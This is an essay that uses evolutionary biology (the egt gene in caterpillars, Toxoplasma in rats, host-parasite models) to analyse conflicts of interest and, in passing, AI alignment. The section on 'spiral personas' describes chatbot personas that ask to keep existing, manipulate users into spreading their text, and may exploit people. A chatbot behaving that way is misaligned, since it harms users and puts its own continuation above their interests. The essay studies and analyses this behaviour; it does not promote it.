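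Genes are the most disputed of these parts. Economists say that a shopper who keeps choosing tea over coffee at the same price reveals a preference for tea, and some evolutionary psychologists apply the same idea to genes. Genes have evolved machinery that corrects copying errors, so they apparently "prefer" not to mutate. They have also evolved defences against cancer, and apparently "prefer" spreading slowly through offspring to spreading quickly through runaway growth in one body. On this view, every adaptation reveals a preference, without implying that DNA has feelings.

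Bourrat and Barron would reject a lone gene as a candidate for having goals. Their test is to move a thing to a random place within its normal environment and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. Most organisms and many cells could, but a typical human gene could not. Elsewhere in the nucleus, it would generally not be copied, because copying has to begin at special sites that the gene lacks. In the fluid outside the nucleus, the cell would not repair any damage to it and might destroy it. Some stretches of DNA, such as autonomous retrotransposons, do better. They carry instructions for the enzymes that copy them to new places in the genome, so they can persist and multiply within the cell.

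This test measures self-sufficiency, however, which is not the same as having a preference. A thermostat and the Go network can't repair or copy themselves either. Bourrat and Barron apply their test only to living things, and they use it to identify things that might have goals, without claiming to settle which ones do.

The disturbance test gives a more direct reason for doubt. If copying errors had become more common, we would have concluded by the same reasoning that genes prefer to mutate. A preference ranking inferred from whatever evolved fits any result, so it predicts nothing. To make the claim testable, a biologist would have to predict how a population will evolve under conditions it has not yet met, such as a new predator or a new drug. Such predictions can succeed, but the adaptation happens in a population of gene copies over many generations, much as thermostats improve through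 the work of their designers. Anyone who attributes a preference to a gene should therefore attribute it to the lineage under selection, and not expect it to predict what a single strand of DNA will do in the short term.

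## Working out whose preferences an outcome serves

When someone with a cold sneezes, the sneeze clears their airway and also spreads the virus to other people in droplets. Because the sneeze benefits both the person and the virus, asking what "the sick body" prefers would mix up their rankings of outcomes. Anyone comparing those rankings first has to identify the two parties and work out which of them the behaviour serves.

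### Immediate target and evolved function

Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon. On a dark beach this takes them to the sea, because open water is brighter at night than the dunes behind them. If a hotel puts lamps along its terrace, the hatchlings may crawl inland and die.

There are two ways to describe what a hatchling ranks highest. Its *immediate target*, the state its steering mechanism moves it towards, is a bright horizon. The mechanism's *evolved function*, the effect for which natural selection favoured it, is getting to the sea. Biologists similarly distinguish "proximate" from "ultimate" explanations of behaviour.

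On a dark beach, a hatchling will crawl the same way whether we take its goal to be light, its immediate target, or reaching the sea, the evolved function. When there are lamps, the two predictions differ, and the hatchling heads for the lamps. The immediate target is therefore the better guide to what one hatchling will do tonight, while the evolved function is the better guide to what happens over many generations. If the lamps stay on and some hatchlings are less drawn to them than others, we should expect that kind to become more common.

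The two readings therefore describe different systems, because the immediate target belongs to the hatchling and the evolved function to its lineage. Whether we find misalignment can depend on which system we consider. Suppose the hotel's owner enjoys watching hatchlings arrive on the terrace. The owner's ranking of outcomes agrees with the hatchling's immediate target but conflicts with the ranking we would give the lineage.

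If we assume that a turtle hatchling heading for a light is trying to reach the water, because that is what the behaviour evolved to do, we will expect it to turn round once it is clearly moving away from the water. We will also wrongly conclude that terrace lamps are good for turtles if we treat reaching the light as the behaviour's evolved function.

### Who gains from a symptom

In 1980, the biologist Paul Ewald proposed sorting the symptoms of infectious disease by who benefits from them. A symptom may be a defence by the host, a manipulation by the parasite, or a side effect that helps neither. This distinction matters for treatment because suppressing a defence could prolong an illness, while suppressing a manipulation could help the patient and protect other people.

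The table adds a row for symptoms that benefit both parties, like the sneeze.

| Who gains | Likely explanation | Expected result of suppressing the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | Host defence | The host does worse |
| Parasite only | Manipulation | The parasite spreads less and the host does no worse |
| Neither | Side effect | The host may feel better, but the infection runs the same course |
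| Both | Defence that the parasite exploits, or a shared interest | Both do worse |

Fever is often a defence, since many microbes grow poorly in a hotter body. The yellow skin of someone with hepatitis is probably a side effect, because it has no known benefit for the patient or the virus. The rabies virus may manipulate its host's behaviour. Penn State's news release *Gypsy moth caterpillars hormonal slaves to virus gene* notes that rabid animals become far more aggressive and that normally nocturnal ones appear during the day. The virus travels in saliva, so it has more chances to spread when its host bites more animals.

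The last column shows how to check a guess. An experimenter blocks the symptom and then measures how the host fares and how far the parasite spreads. This applies the disturbance test from the previous section to the host and the parasite at once.

A benefit today doesn't prove that a symptom evolved to provide it. Healthy animals also sneeze to expel dust, so sneezing probably evolved as a defence and now also helps cold viruses spread. A symptom that harms the host can still be a defence, because an immune response can misfire.

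### When a changed behaviour counts as manipulation

Side effects are especially hard to rule out when the symptom is a change in behaviour. A fish weakened by worms is easier for a heron to catch. If the worms can breed only inside herons, the weakness helps them, but it might be just a side effect of illness.

In 1995, the parasitologist Robert Poulin set out four criteria for treating a change in a host's behaviour as an adaptation:

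- **Complexity.** The change involves several coordinated parts, which illness alone would be unlikely to produce.
- **Fit to a purpose.** The details suit what the parasite or the host needs.
- **Independent origins.** Similar changes have evolved separately in unrelated lineages.
- **Effect on fitness.** The change measurably improves the survival or reproduction of one of the parties.

The adaptation counts as manipulation if it benefits the parasite rather than the host. *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, by Hoover, Grove and colleagues, describes the fungus *Ophiocordyceps*, which seems to qualify. An infected ant moves to a part of the forest canopy where conditions are ideal for the fungus to produce and spread its spores. The ant then clamps its jaws onto a leaf vein, which holds it in place after it dies.

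This behaviour has several steps, and the ant's final position suits the fungus. Some viruses also make caterpillars climb before they die, so this kind of climbing has evolved more than once. A biologist could check the fourth criterion by moving dead ants to the forest floor and seeing whether the fungus infects fewer new hosts from there.

The fourth criterion matters most, because the others are only indirect signs of a benefit. A parasite could manipulate its host in a simple way, such as by blocking one hormone, and a general illness could disrupt behaviour in complicated ways.

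### A virus gene and the height at which caterpillars die

Biologists have known for over a century that caterpillars infected with baculoviruses climb before they die. In 2011, Hoover and colleagues traced this behaviour in spongy moths to a single gene in the virus. Healthy spongy moth caterpillars feed on leaves at night and hide from birds in bark or soil during the day. Infected ones climb to the treetops, die and liquefy, and rain helps spread millions of virus particles over the leaves below.

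The gene, *egt*, carries the instructions for an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. Hoover and colleagues infected caterpillars with six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with a working *egt*, two had *egt* disrupted by an inserted gene, and two had the disrupted *egt* replaced with a working one. A seventh group of caterpillars received an injection without any virus.

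Each caterpillar lived alone in a tall plastic bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb. For most of the infection, the caterpillars behaved alike whether or not their virus had a working *egt* gene. In the late stage, those infected with a virus whose *egt* gene was disrupted returned to the bottom and died there, while those infected with a natural strain died high up. Caterpillars infected with a virus whose *egt* gene had been restored also died high up.

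Restoring the gene was an important control. If the caterpillars had stopped dying high up only because the engineering had damaged the virus in some other way, putting *egt* back should not have reversed the change. The experiment is therefore good evidence that *egt* affects where the caterpillar dies. Richard Dawkins coined the term "extended phenotype" for a gene's effects beyond the body that carries it, and here a viral gene changes the caterpillar's behaviour.

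It is less clear what an infected caterpillar is steering towards. Penn State reports two suggestions from the research team. The caterpillar may have a constant urge to eat because it never gets the cue to stop eating and moult, or it may climb to moult and then stay there when the moult fails. The bottles had food only at the bottom, so caterpillars that died at the top weren't simply following food. They could still have been following a rule such as "when hungry, climb", which would lead them to leaves in a forest.

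Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) offer a different explanation in *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*. They say that spongy moth caterpillars normally move down to moult. In their account, the natural virus prevents moulting, so the caterpillar stays up in the tree, while a caterpillar whose virus lacks *egt* goes down to moult and dies there. The gene would then affect where the caterpillar dies without directly causing it to climb.

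Their own experiment used another virus and its only host, the beet armyworm. They kept infected caterpillars in glass jars 12 centimetres high, lit from above, and recorded each one's height in the jar twice a day. The table shows the results for groups of 52 to 59 caterpillars. The average times to death come from a separate test.

| Virus | Average time to death | First deaths in the jars | Where caterpillars died |
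|---|---|---|---|
| Two strains with *egt* intact | 74 hours | 67 hours | High |
| *egt* removed | 65 hours | 43 hours | Low |
| *egt* restored | 76 hours | 67 hours | High |

Caterpillars infected with the intact strains began to climb about 52 hours after infection. By then, almost all the caterpillars infected with the virus lacking *egt* had died. Han and colleagues conclude that the gene keeps the caterpillar alive long enough to climb and that other virus genes probably cause the climbing. They also made a virus that still copied *egt* into RNA but could not make the enzyme from it. Caterpillars infected with this virus also died low down, which suggests that the gene acts through the enzyme rather than the RNA.

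The gene doesn't have the same effect in every species. Han and colleagues report that beet armyworms and cabbage loopers infected with a third baculovirus still died high up after *egt* was removed from the virus. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* reports that removing the gene from the silkworm's virus didn't change the host's behaviour. So infected caterpillars climb before death even in some species where *egt* isn't needed for it.

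The gene may also have evolved for a different reason. Penn State quotes Hoover as saying that a caterpillar stops feeding for 24 hours while it prepares to moult. Blocking the moult therefore gives the virus a bigger host to turn into new virus. If selection favoured *egt* for this reason, the caterpillar's position at death might have begun as a side effect. Dying high up could still help the virus spread, but the 2011 experiment measured where caterpillars died, not how many others they infected.

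A judge also has to decide whose interests to weigh against the virus's. The infected caterpillar will almost certainly die before it can breed, so where it dies doesn't change how many offspring it has, but it may affect relatives feeding on the leaves below. If we rank outcomes for the caterpillar by fitness, including the success of relatives that share its genes, dying in the treetops can count as worse than dying in the soil.

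### Toxoplasma, rodents and cats

The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. A parasite in a rodent can reach that stage of its life cycle if a cat eats the rodent. Many experiments have found that infected rats and mice lose their normal aversion to the smell of cats, and some have found that they are attracted to it. Researchers call this "fatal attraction", but they still disagree about whether it is a specific manipulation or part of a more general effect of infection.

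*The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour* (Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) provides the most recent evidence for manipulation. The parasite makes an enzyme that helps produce dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. To test whether this enzyme affects behaviour, the researchers engineered parasites to make different amounts of it.

In the experiment, rats could choose between areas with different smells, one of which was cat urine. There were 24 uninfected rats, 23 with the natural parasite and 38 with one of three engineered strains, which made normal, raised or high amounts of the enzyme. Uninfected rats spent the smallest share of their time near the cat urine, and rats with the natural parasite spent the largest. Among rats with an engineered strain, the share rose with the amount of enzyme the strain made.

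This pattern suggests that the enzyme contributes to the effect but cannot fully explain it. The natural parasite, with a normal amount of enzyme, changed behaviour more than the engineered strain that made the most enzyme. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues think that genetic engineering may have weakened the parasites in general. The engineered groups were also small, with 11 to 15 rats each.

Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, ran a wide range of tests on mice and reached a different conclusion. When bobcat urine was the only unfamiliar smell available, infected mice were clearly attracted to it. But when fox and guinea pig smells were also available, infected mice spent more time with those two than uninfected mice did, and showed no special interest in the bobcat urine. An experiment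 that used only cat urine would have made a general loss of caution look like an attraction to cats.

The infected mice were also bolder in other ways. They spent more time near an anaesthetised rat, even though rats can prey on mice, and readily touched an experimenter's hand. The more parasite cysts they had in their brains, the more their behaviour changed. Boillat and colleagues attribute the changes to brain inflammation. If they are right, the changes look more like a side effect.

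Species may explain part of the disagreement. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues argue that mice are a poor model because the infection often makes them generally ill, whereas none of their rats showed signs of sickness. *Toxoplasma gondii induced cognitive impairment in rats via dysregulation of dopamine receptors* also found that infected rats were attracted to cat urine but not to dog urine. This supports a specific effect in rats, but doesn't show the same effect in mice.

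A general loss of fear could still benefit the parasite. Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* that *Toxoplasma* can persist without sexual reproduction, passing from prey to predator and from mother to offspring. A fox that eats an infected mouse may therefore become a new host, although the parasite can't reproduce sexually in it. Evidence that the effect isn't specific to cats weakens the case for manipulation but doesn't refute it.

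Poulin's fourth criterion still has the weakest support. *Testosterone Acts Within the Medial Amygdala of Rats to Reduce Innate Fear* (2020) notes that there was still no unequivocal evidence that predators catch infected rats more often. Measuring how long rats spend near a dish of urine tests this only indirectly.

A Swiss field study, *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* (2023), came closer to measuring this. It found the parasite in 7 of 63 water voles that cats had caught, but in none of 48 that people had trapped. If infection made no difference to how a vole was caught, there would be about a 1 in 60 chance of all seven infected animals being in the cats' group.

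This is suggestive, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Cats could have hunted closer to houses, where there are more cat droppings and so more infected voles. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow infected and uninfected animals living in the same place and see which ones the cats caught.

### How the level of description changes the verdict

Suppose that infection does attract a rat to cats. Whose preferences this serves then depends on how we describe the rat when we compare it with the parasite's lineage. In terms of fitness, the parasite's lineage does better if the rat approaches a cat, because the parasite can reproduce sexually in cats.

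| Description of the rat | Ranked higher | Compared with the parasite's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| The infected rat's immediate target | Approaching the cat smell | Agrees |
| The same rat's immediate target before infection | Keeping away | Opposed |
| The rat's lineage, ranked by fitness | Keeping away from cats | Opposed |

If a judge looks only at the first row, the parasite and the rat seem perfectly aligned, but that is because the infection changed what the rat steers towards. A persuasive salesman who left every customer wanting what he sold would seem aligned with his customers for the same reason. When one party can alter the other's preferences, the judge should record the other's ranking both before and after the change.

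In the last row, the rat and *Toxoplasma* have opposed rankings because being eaten by a cat is bad for the rat's lineage and good for the parasite's. This would be true even if the parasite did nothing to get the rat eaten. The experiments test a separate claim, that the parasite changes the rat's behaviour in its own favour.

Whose preferences a behavioural change serves also depends on the host. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues suggest that the changes reported in infected people are probably an unavoidable by-product of changes that help the parasite in rodents. Cats rarely eat people, so the changes in humans may benefit neither the parasite nor the person.

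Some writers on AI conclude more broadly that a single system can be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. They start with an ant colony, which an economist might describe as a market, a biologist as one large organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that processes information. Each description helps predict part of what the colony does.

They then imagine a company run entirely by AI systems. An economist sees that it obeys the rules of the market and earns money for its shareholders. A decision theorist sees that its component programs pursue the objectives their designers set. A researcher on cooperation sees it driving a race between companies that leaves everyone worse off. A biologist sees a system that is efficient now but would collapse after a shock. The first two might call the company aligned, and the last two misaligned.

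This is a good reason to look at a system in more than one way, but the verdicts don't contradict each other once we name who the system is being compared with. The economist compares the company with its shareholders, the decision theorist compares the company's programs with their designers, and the researcher on cooperation compares the company with everyone the race affects. The biologist has found a weakness, which needn't involve a conflict with anyone.

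The first party can change as well. An ant that dies defending its nest may serve the colony's ranking but not its own survival, so "the ants" is too vague for a judge to use. The judge has to specify whether the party is the individual ant or the colony and, for the AI company, whether it is one program or the whole firm.

### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

AI researchers often compare training a machine with the evolution of humans. Nate Soares, among others, has argued that natural selection shaped our ancestors for genetic success, but that the people it produced don't pursue that goal. They want food, sex and company, and once they understood how reproduction worked, they used contraception. These researchers worry that training could likewise produce a capable AI with aims other than the ones it was trained for.

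Sexual desire is an immediate target, and reproduction is its evolved function. For most of our history, desire led fairly reliably to reproduction. Contraception separates the two, much as the terrace lamps separate the turtle hatchlings' immediate target from its function, except that people use contraception knowingly.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, a LessWrong post, argues that evolution is instead an example of successful alignment. If we score evolution by how many copies of a species' genes exist, humans do more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. People didn't need to think about genetic success, because a mixture of drives produced it anyway. Many people also consciously want descendants, and if the other drives failed too often, genes that strengthen this wish would spread.

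The post adds that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the remains of civilisations built by species that later died out, but we haven't found any. This is weak evidence, since we know of only one species that has developed advanced technology, and we can't tell from its success so far whether it will last.

Critics replying to the post say it uses the wrong score. They argue that natural selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One imagines a gene that helps its carriers reproduce but makes reproduction harder for the whole species.

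Suppose carriers always leave 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone leaves fewer offspring as the gene spreads. The table gives invented figures for the average number of surviving offspring per animal, where 1 keeps the population steady.

| Share of animals with the gene | Offspring of a non-carrier | Offspring of a carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.935 |
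| Almost all | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Carriers do better than non-carriers in every row, so the gene keeps spreading. Once almost every animal has it, the population shrinks by nearly a quarter each generation. Ranking outcomes by the gene's share relative to rival genes correctly predicts that it will spread, whereas ranking them by its total number of copies would predict that selection stops it.

The post's defender replies that a gene that took over a species while reducing it from a million animals to ten would be a strange example of success. He also argues that selection acts on whole genomes and groups as well as single genes, so other groups may outcompete those ruined by a selfish gene. His critics accept that selection between groups occurs, but think it is much weaker than selection within them.

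The critics have a stronger case about which ranking to use, because theirs better predicts which genes will spread. A couple who could raise four children but choose to have none prefer an outcome that this ranking places lower, because it gives their genes a smaller share of the next generation. If a gene lineage can have preferences, the couple are misaligned with their gene lineages on at least this choice.

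The number of humans alive doesn't refute this. As one of the critics points out, inferring agreement from a good result is as unsafe as inferring conflict from a bad one.

The post is still right that misalignment need not lead to ruin. Most people want to survive, and many want children, so their preferences overlap a great deal with what would spread their genes. Contraception shows that a process can produce a system with different aims, but not how different those aims will be or what damage they will do.

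### A friendly persona and the text that spreads it

In 2025, some chatbot users began sharing messages that led other people's chatbots to adopt similar characters. These "spiral personas" often used mystical language, asked to continue existing and encouraged users to spread the messages. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Douglas asks what we should expect if the personas behave like parasites.

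Douglas begins by asking what is being copied. A user pastes text into a chatbot, the chatbot produces a persona, and the persona encourages the user to post more text, which someone else pastes into another chatbot. He concludes that the parasite is the pattern in the text, which can't act alone, much like a virus, and that the persona is closer to a symptom.

A persona's goodwill is therefore poor evidence about the pattern. Suppose a persona tells a lonely user that it wants only peace and friendship, and it does behave that way in conversation. The user may find it so appealing that they neglect their work to post its messages all day. This spreads the pattern and harms the user, even though the persona never lies. Douglas adds that patterns might spread better if they produce personas that seem to suffer, or really do, because people want to help those personas.

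How a pattern spreads should affect how much harm it does. If it depends on a long relationship with one user, Douglas expects it to do less damage, because a user who breaks down can no longer keep it going. If it spreads through public posts, the user only has to function long enough to post, and a dramatic breakdown may even attract attention. If it spreads by getting into the training data of future models, it no longer depends on the user once the text is online. If AI systems pass it directly to one another, harming people does not slow its spread.

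Douglas predicted that different strains of persona would appear, each suited to one way of spreading. If the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, or if single personas often spread in several ways at once, he would take this as evidence against the comparison with parasites.

Critics object that chatbot personas don't evolve the way parasites do. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its performance. Copies of the finished model are exact, so selection has no mutations to act on. On this view, an AI that exploits people is more likely to have learned that exploitation works than to have evolved to do it. Its aims would then matter much more than Douglas allows.

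This is a strong argument against treating the model as the parasite, but Douglas is talking about the text. Copies of the text vary because people edit messages before reposting them and chatbots rewrite them. For natural selection to work, some variants must also spread better than others and pass on the features that help them spread. This can happen without anyone intending it, but the claim that it does happen needs evidence.

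Douglas himself lists several reasons why the comparison with parasites might not hold. Patterns of text can mix freely, so a strain may not stay distinct for long. Companies replace their models every few months, which could wipe out a pattern before it adapts. Language models can also reason about what works, which parasites can't. He suggests watching what happens when companies try to filter out these patterns, to see whether the versions that get through look like the result of careful planning or of trial and error.

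A simpler explanation is that companies may have trained their chatbots to produce answers that users like, and some users like vague spiritual talk. Similar personas would then appear in many places even if no text passed between them. The behaviour would serve whatever measure of user approval the company trained the model on, so the judge should compare the user with the company or its model instead of with a pattern of text. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by taking the shared messages away from a group of users and seeing whether the personas still appear.

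## Testing whether two sets of preferences conflict

After identifying two parties and how each ranks outcomes, a judge looks for an outcome they can affect and checks whether they would change it in opposite directions. Evolutionary biologists have developed ways to do this by measuring what helps or harms each party, without having to ask them anything.

### Outcomes that two parties both affect

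A phenotype is any observable trait of an organism. Some traits depend on more than one organism. For example, how much of a leaf an insect eats depends on the insect's appetite and on the plant's toughness and toxins. *Joint phenotypes, evolutionary conflict and the fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Queller, 2014) calls such a trait a *joint phenotype*.

*Evolutionary Conflict* (Queller and Strassmann, 2018) uses this idea to define conflict in general. Two parties are in conflict when both can affect a joint phenotype but gain from pushing it in opposite directions. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

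| Joint phenotype | One party's push | The other party's push |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an impala's flesh | The cheetah runs fast | The impala turns sharply |
| Use of a host's red blood cells | The malaria parasite makes more parasites in them | The host fills them with haemoglobin to carry oxygen |
| Blood flow to the placenta | Placental cells digest the lining of the mother's arteries | The mother's arteries form spirals |
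| Which egret chick gets fed | Large chicks harass small ones | Small chicks try to avoid the blows |

In *Long-term evolutionary conflict, Sisyphean arms races, and power in Fisher's geometric model*, Scott and Queller (2019) write a joint phenotype *z* as a function of two *private traits*, *z* = *f*(*x*, *y*), where each trait belongs to only one party. For the cheetah and the impala, *x* could be the cheetah's speed, *y* the impala's agility and *z* the chance that the cheetah catches the impala.

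This is slightly narrower than the definition of conflict used for misalignment, which requires that at least one party can affect the outcome. If a farmer drains a marsh, the frogs living there can't affect the water level, so it isn't a joint phenotype, but the farmer and the frogs can still be misaligned over it.

### Opposite signs

To see whether two parties gain from opposite changes, Queller and Strassmann use a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. The covariance of fitness *w* and a joint phenotype *z* is

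cov(*w*, *z*) = average of (*w* − mean *w*) × (*z* − mean *z*).

The covariance between fitness *w* and a trait *z*, cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if individuals with a higher *z* tend to be fitter, and negative if they tend to be less fit. Two parties have a conflict of interest at those values of *z* where cov(*w*₁, *z*) and cov(*w*₂, *z*) have opposite signs. If the parties are relatives, each one's *w* must also include its effect on the success of its kin.

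For an invented example, let *z* be the number of seconds a solitary bee spends at a flower. The bee needs time to drink, and the plant needs the bee to stay long enough to pick up pollen and then carry it elsewhere. Suppose the best *z* is 6 seconds for the plant and 10 seconds for the bee. A biologist watches four pairs, each a plant and the bee that visits it.

| Length of visit (seconds) | Seeds the plant produces | Offspring the bee raises |
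|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 7 | 29 | 13 |
| 9 | 26 | 16 |
| 10 | 23 | 18 |

The covariances with visit length have opposite signs, −4.25 for the plants and +5.25 for the bees, so the plants and bees are in conflict over visits of this length. The sizes of the covariances can't be compared, because one is measured in seeds and the other in bees.

At other lengths there may be no conflict. If all the visits lasted less than 6 seconds, longer visits would help both parties and both covariances would be positive. If all the visits lasted more than 10 seconds, both covariances would be negative. A verdict of conflict therefore applies only to the range of outcomes tested, and a judge should state that range.

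A covariance can also have a misleading sign. Suppose bees stay longer at vigorous plants because these have more nectar. Vigorous plants also produce more seeds, so plants with longer visits could have more seeds even if each extra second reduced the number of seeds. The biologist could rule this out by changing the length of visits, for example by shooing some bees away early, and then counting the seeds.

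### Potential and actual conflict

Queller and Strassmann distinguish conflicts of interest, which they call potential conflicts, from actual conflicts. Two parties are in *potential conflict* if selection should favour their pushing a joint phenotype in opposite directions, given enough genetic variation. They are in *actual conflict* if they do push it in opposite directions because of past conflicts of interest.

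An actual conflict can continue after selection has stopped. If every cheetah in a population ran equally fast, speed couldn't explain why some cheetahs left more offspring than others, so there would be no covariance to measure. But a cheetah chasing an impala would still be in conflict with it.

*The evolutionary outcome of sexual conflict* (Lessells, 2006) explains how a potential conflict between males and females becomes an actual one. When the best value of a trait differs between the sexes, selection favours individuals of each sex that move the trait towards their own best value and resist the other sex's efforts.

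Conflicting preferences don't always lead to a visible struggle. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe write in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* (2024) that conflicts of interest occur at every level of life, from genes to competing individuals. They conclude that some processes must resolve these conflicts or reduce their effects, because many bodies, mating pairs and societies still work very well.

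Potential conflict is closer to misalignment than actual conflict is, because it concerns what each party would gain rather than what it is doing. The chief executive whose contract deters him from taking bonuses is in potential conflict with the shareholders even if he never takes one. Actual conflict is good evidence that the parties rank outcomes in opposing ways, but it can also result from a mistake about the facts.

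### Competition without a shared outcome

Faster cheetahs may gradually replace slower ones, but Queller and Strassmann don't count this alone as a conflict between them. A slow cheetah in one valley doesn't eat any less because a fast one is hunting in another. But if they race for the same impala, each affects whether the other eats it, so they are in conflict. Plants that shade each other are in conflict over sunlight for the same reason.

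This exclusion is especially important if a judge ranks outcomes for a lineage by its share of the next generation. One lineage's share can rise only if the combined share of the others falls, so rivals would be opposed over anything that helped either one, even if they never met. The judge learns more by asking which particular trait or resource both lineages affect. Queller and Strassmann also exclude trade-offs within one organism and genes that correct each other's overshoots, although both can look like conflict.

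### A tool for controlling the other party

Kokko and Jennions (2014), in *The Relationship between Sexual Selection and Sexual Conflict*, offer a thought experiment that doesn't require a covariance. An individual of one sex is given a tool that can change what an individual of the other sex does. There is sexual conflict if using the tool would increase the user's relative fitness and lower the other's fitness.

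Day and McLeod (2018), in *The Role of Phenotypic Plasticity in Moderating Evolutionary Conflict*, describe the tool as effortless to use. Real ways of controlling someone take effort, so a party may leave the other alone only because interfering would be too hard. Assuming an effortless tool makes it possible to test whether a party would gain from interfering, regardless of how hard it would be in practice.

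It also matters whether the other party loses. Suppose a bee usually leaves a flower after 4 seconds. If the plant could make it stay for 5, both would gain, so this change doesn't reveal a conflict. If the bee usually stays for 8 seconds and the plant could cut the visit to 7, the plant would gain and the bee would lose, so their preferences conflict.

If a tool passes the test, the outcomes before and after its use form an opposed pair. That is enough for a conflict if either party can affect which outcome occurs.

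Gardner and Ubeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, apply similar reasoning to genes within one body. They imagine giving full control over a trait to one gene, then to another, and ask whether both genes would benefit from the same change. They acknowledge that genes don't literally have agendas.

One of their examples is a male animal that can help his mother's other offspring, in a species where females mate with many males. Most of his genes had an even chance of coming from his mother, so the chance that one of her other offspring carries a copy of such a gene is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A gene on his X chromosome certainly came from his mother, so the chance for that gene is 0.5.

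Suppose that if the male helps, he has one fewer offspring and a sibling has three more. The effect on copies of an ordinary gene is −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, and the effect on copies of an X-linked gene is −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5. Selection therefore favours helping at the X-linked gene and opposes it at the ordinary gene. If the sibling gained five offspring instead of three, both effects would be positive and the conflict over this act would disappear.

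### Conflicts that depend on the available options

Rowe and Day (2006), in *Detecting sexual conflict and sexually antagonistic coevolution*, point out that a conflict can depend on which kinds of individual exist. They imagine a species in which males compete for females, and each female then keeps one mate for life. Aggression during mating harms the female, and because the male's success depends entirely on hers, both do better if he is gentle.

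Suppose the males that are most aggressive during mating are also the most aggressive towards rivals, and that aggression towards rivals helps them win mates. Selection may then favour aggressive males even though aggression during mating harms their mates. Rowe and Day count this as a conflict. The conflict would end if the two kinds of aggression became genetically separate, because males could then be aggressive towards rivals without being aggressive towards their mates.

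Both sexes would do best with a male like that, but none exists yet. The farmer and the road-keeper were in the same position when their ditch silted up.

The answer may also depend on what the imaginary tool can do. If it changed only how the male behaved during mating, both sexes would use it to make him gentler, so there would be no conflict. But the sexes would conflict over a tool that changed his aggression in every setting, because making him gentler everywhere would help the female but could prevent him from winning a mate. Anyone applying the test therefore has to say which changes are possible.

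### A host and its parasite

Day and McLeod use a model of infectious disease to show how two parties can settle into a stable state and still be in conflict. Hosts are either susceptible or infected. All hosts give birth at rate *b* and die of other causes at rate *d*. Infected hosts also die of the disease at rate *v* (the parasite's *virulence*) and recover at rate *c* (the host's *clearance rate*, which represents its immune response). The parasite spreads between hosts at rate *β*.

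Each party controls one trait, and changing it involves a trade-off. A host that clears infections faster has fewer offspring, so *b* falls as *c* rises. A parasite that does less damage also spreads less, so *β* falls as *v* falls.

An infection ends when the host recovers or dies, which happens at a total rate of *d* + *c* + *v*. It therefore lasts 1/(*d* + *c* + *v*) on average. Multiplying this by the rate of spread gives the measure of parasite fitness:

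*P* = *β* / (*d* + *c* + *v*).

When host numbers are steady, there are 1/*P* susceptible hosts. A parasite with a higher *P* can persist with fewer susceptible hosts than its rivals, so it displaces them.

We can find the number of infected hosts by setting births equal to deaths, which gives the measure of host fitness:

*H* = (*b* − *d*)(*d* + *c* + *v*) / [*β*(*d* + *v* − *b*)].

A host type with a higher *H* can maintain its numbers with more infected hosts around it, so it displaces other host types.

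Day and McLeod set *β* = √*v* and *b* = *b*₀ − *ac*² to draw their graphs. The table uses *d* = 1, *a* = 1/16 and *b*₀ = 33/16. These values are only illustrative, so only the direction of each change in fitness matters.

| Situation | Clearance *c* | Virulence *v* | Parasite fitness *P* | Host fitness *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 1 | 2 | 0.354 | 2.83 |
| Lower virulence | 1 | 1.5 | 0.350 | 5.72 |
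| Slower clearance | 0.5 | 2 | 0.404 | 2.72 |
| Both changes | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.408 | 5.66 |

In the first row, neither party can do better by changing its own trait. When *c* is 1, a virulence of 2 gives the highest *P*, and when *v* is 2, a clearance rate of 1 gives the highest *H*.

The next two rows apply the tool test. If the host could lower the parasite's virulence to 1.5, host fitness would rise from 2.83 to 5.72 and parasite fitness would fall from 0.354 to 0.350. If the parasite could lower the host's clearance rate to 0.5, parasite fitness would rise to 0.404 and host fitness would fall to 2.72. Each party would gain from a change that lowers the other's fitness, so they are in conflict.

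The last row shows that they also have a common interest. If the parasite were milder *and* the host cleared infections more slowly, both would do better than at equilibrium. But this state would not last, because with *v* at 1.5, a host would do better still by raising *c* from 0.5 to about 0.79. More virulent parasites would then spread, because faster clearance gives a parasite less time to benefit from keeping its host alive. These changes would continue until both returned to equilibrium.

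Day and McLeod also ask what happens if the host can adjust its immune response to the parasite it has caught. In the example, a milder parasite with a virulence of 1.5 would then face a clearance rate of about 0.79 instead of 1. Its fitness would be 0.372, higher than at equilibrium, so milder parasites would spread. The host would benefit too, with a fitness of 5.77.

In other versions of the model, however, the host's best response to a more virulent parasite is to clear it *more slowly*. A parasite can then gain by becoming more virulent, and the host ends up worse off even though it is responding as well as it can. Day and McLeod show that when only one party can adjust, the other always benefits, because it can exploit that party's response. McLeod and Day (2017) had earlier studied the same effect in mating, where a female can often respond to what a male has already done, in *Female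 plasticity tends to reduce sexual conflict*.

### Why a quiet relationship can hide a conflict

The hosts and parasites still conflict at equilibrium, because each would benefit if the other behaved differently. An observer might miss the conflict because nothing is changing.

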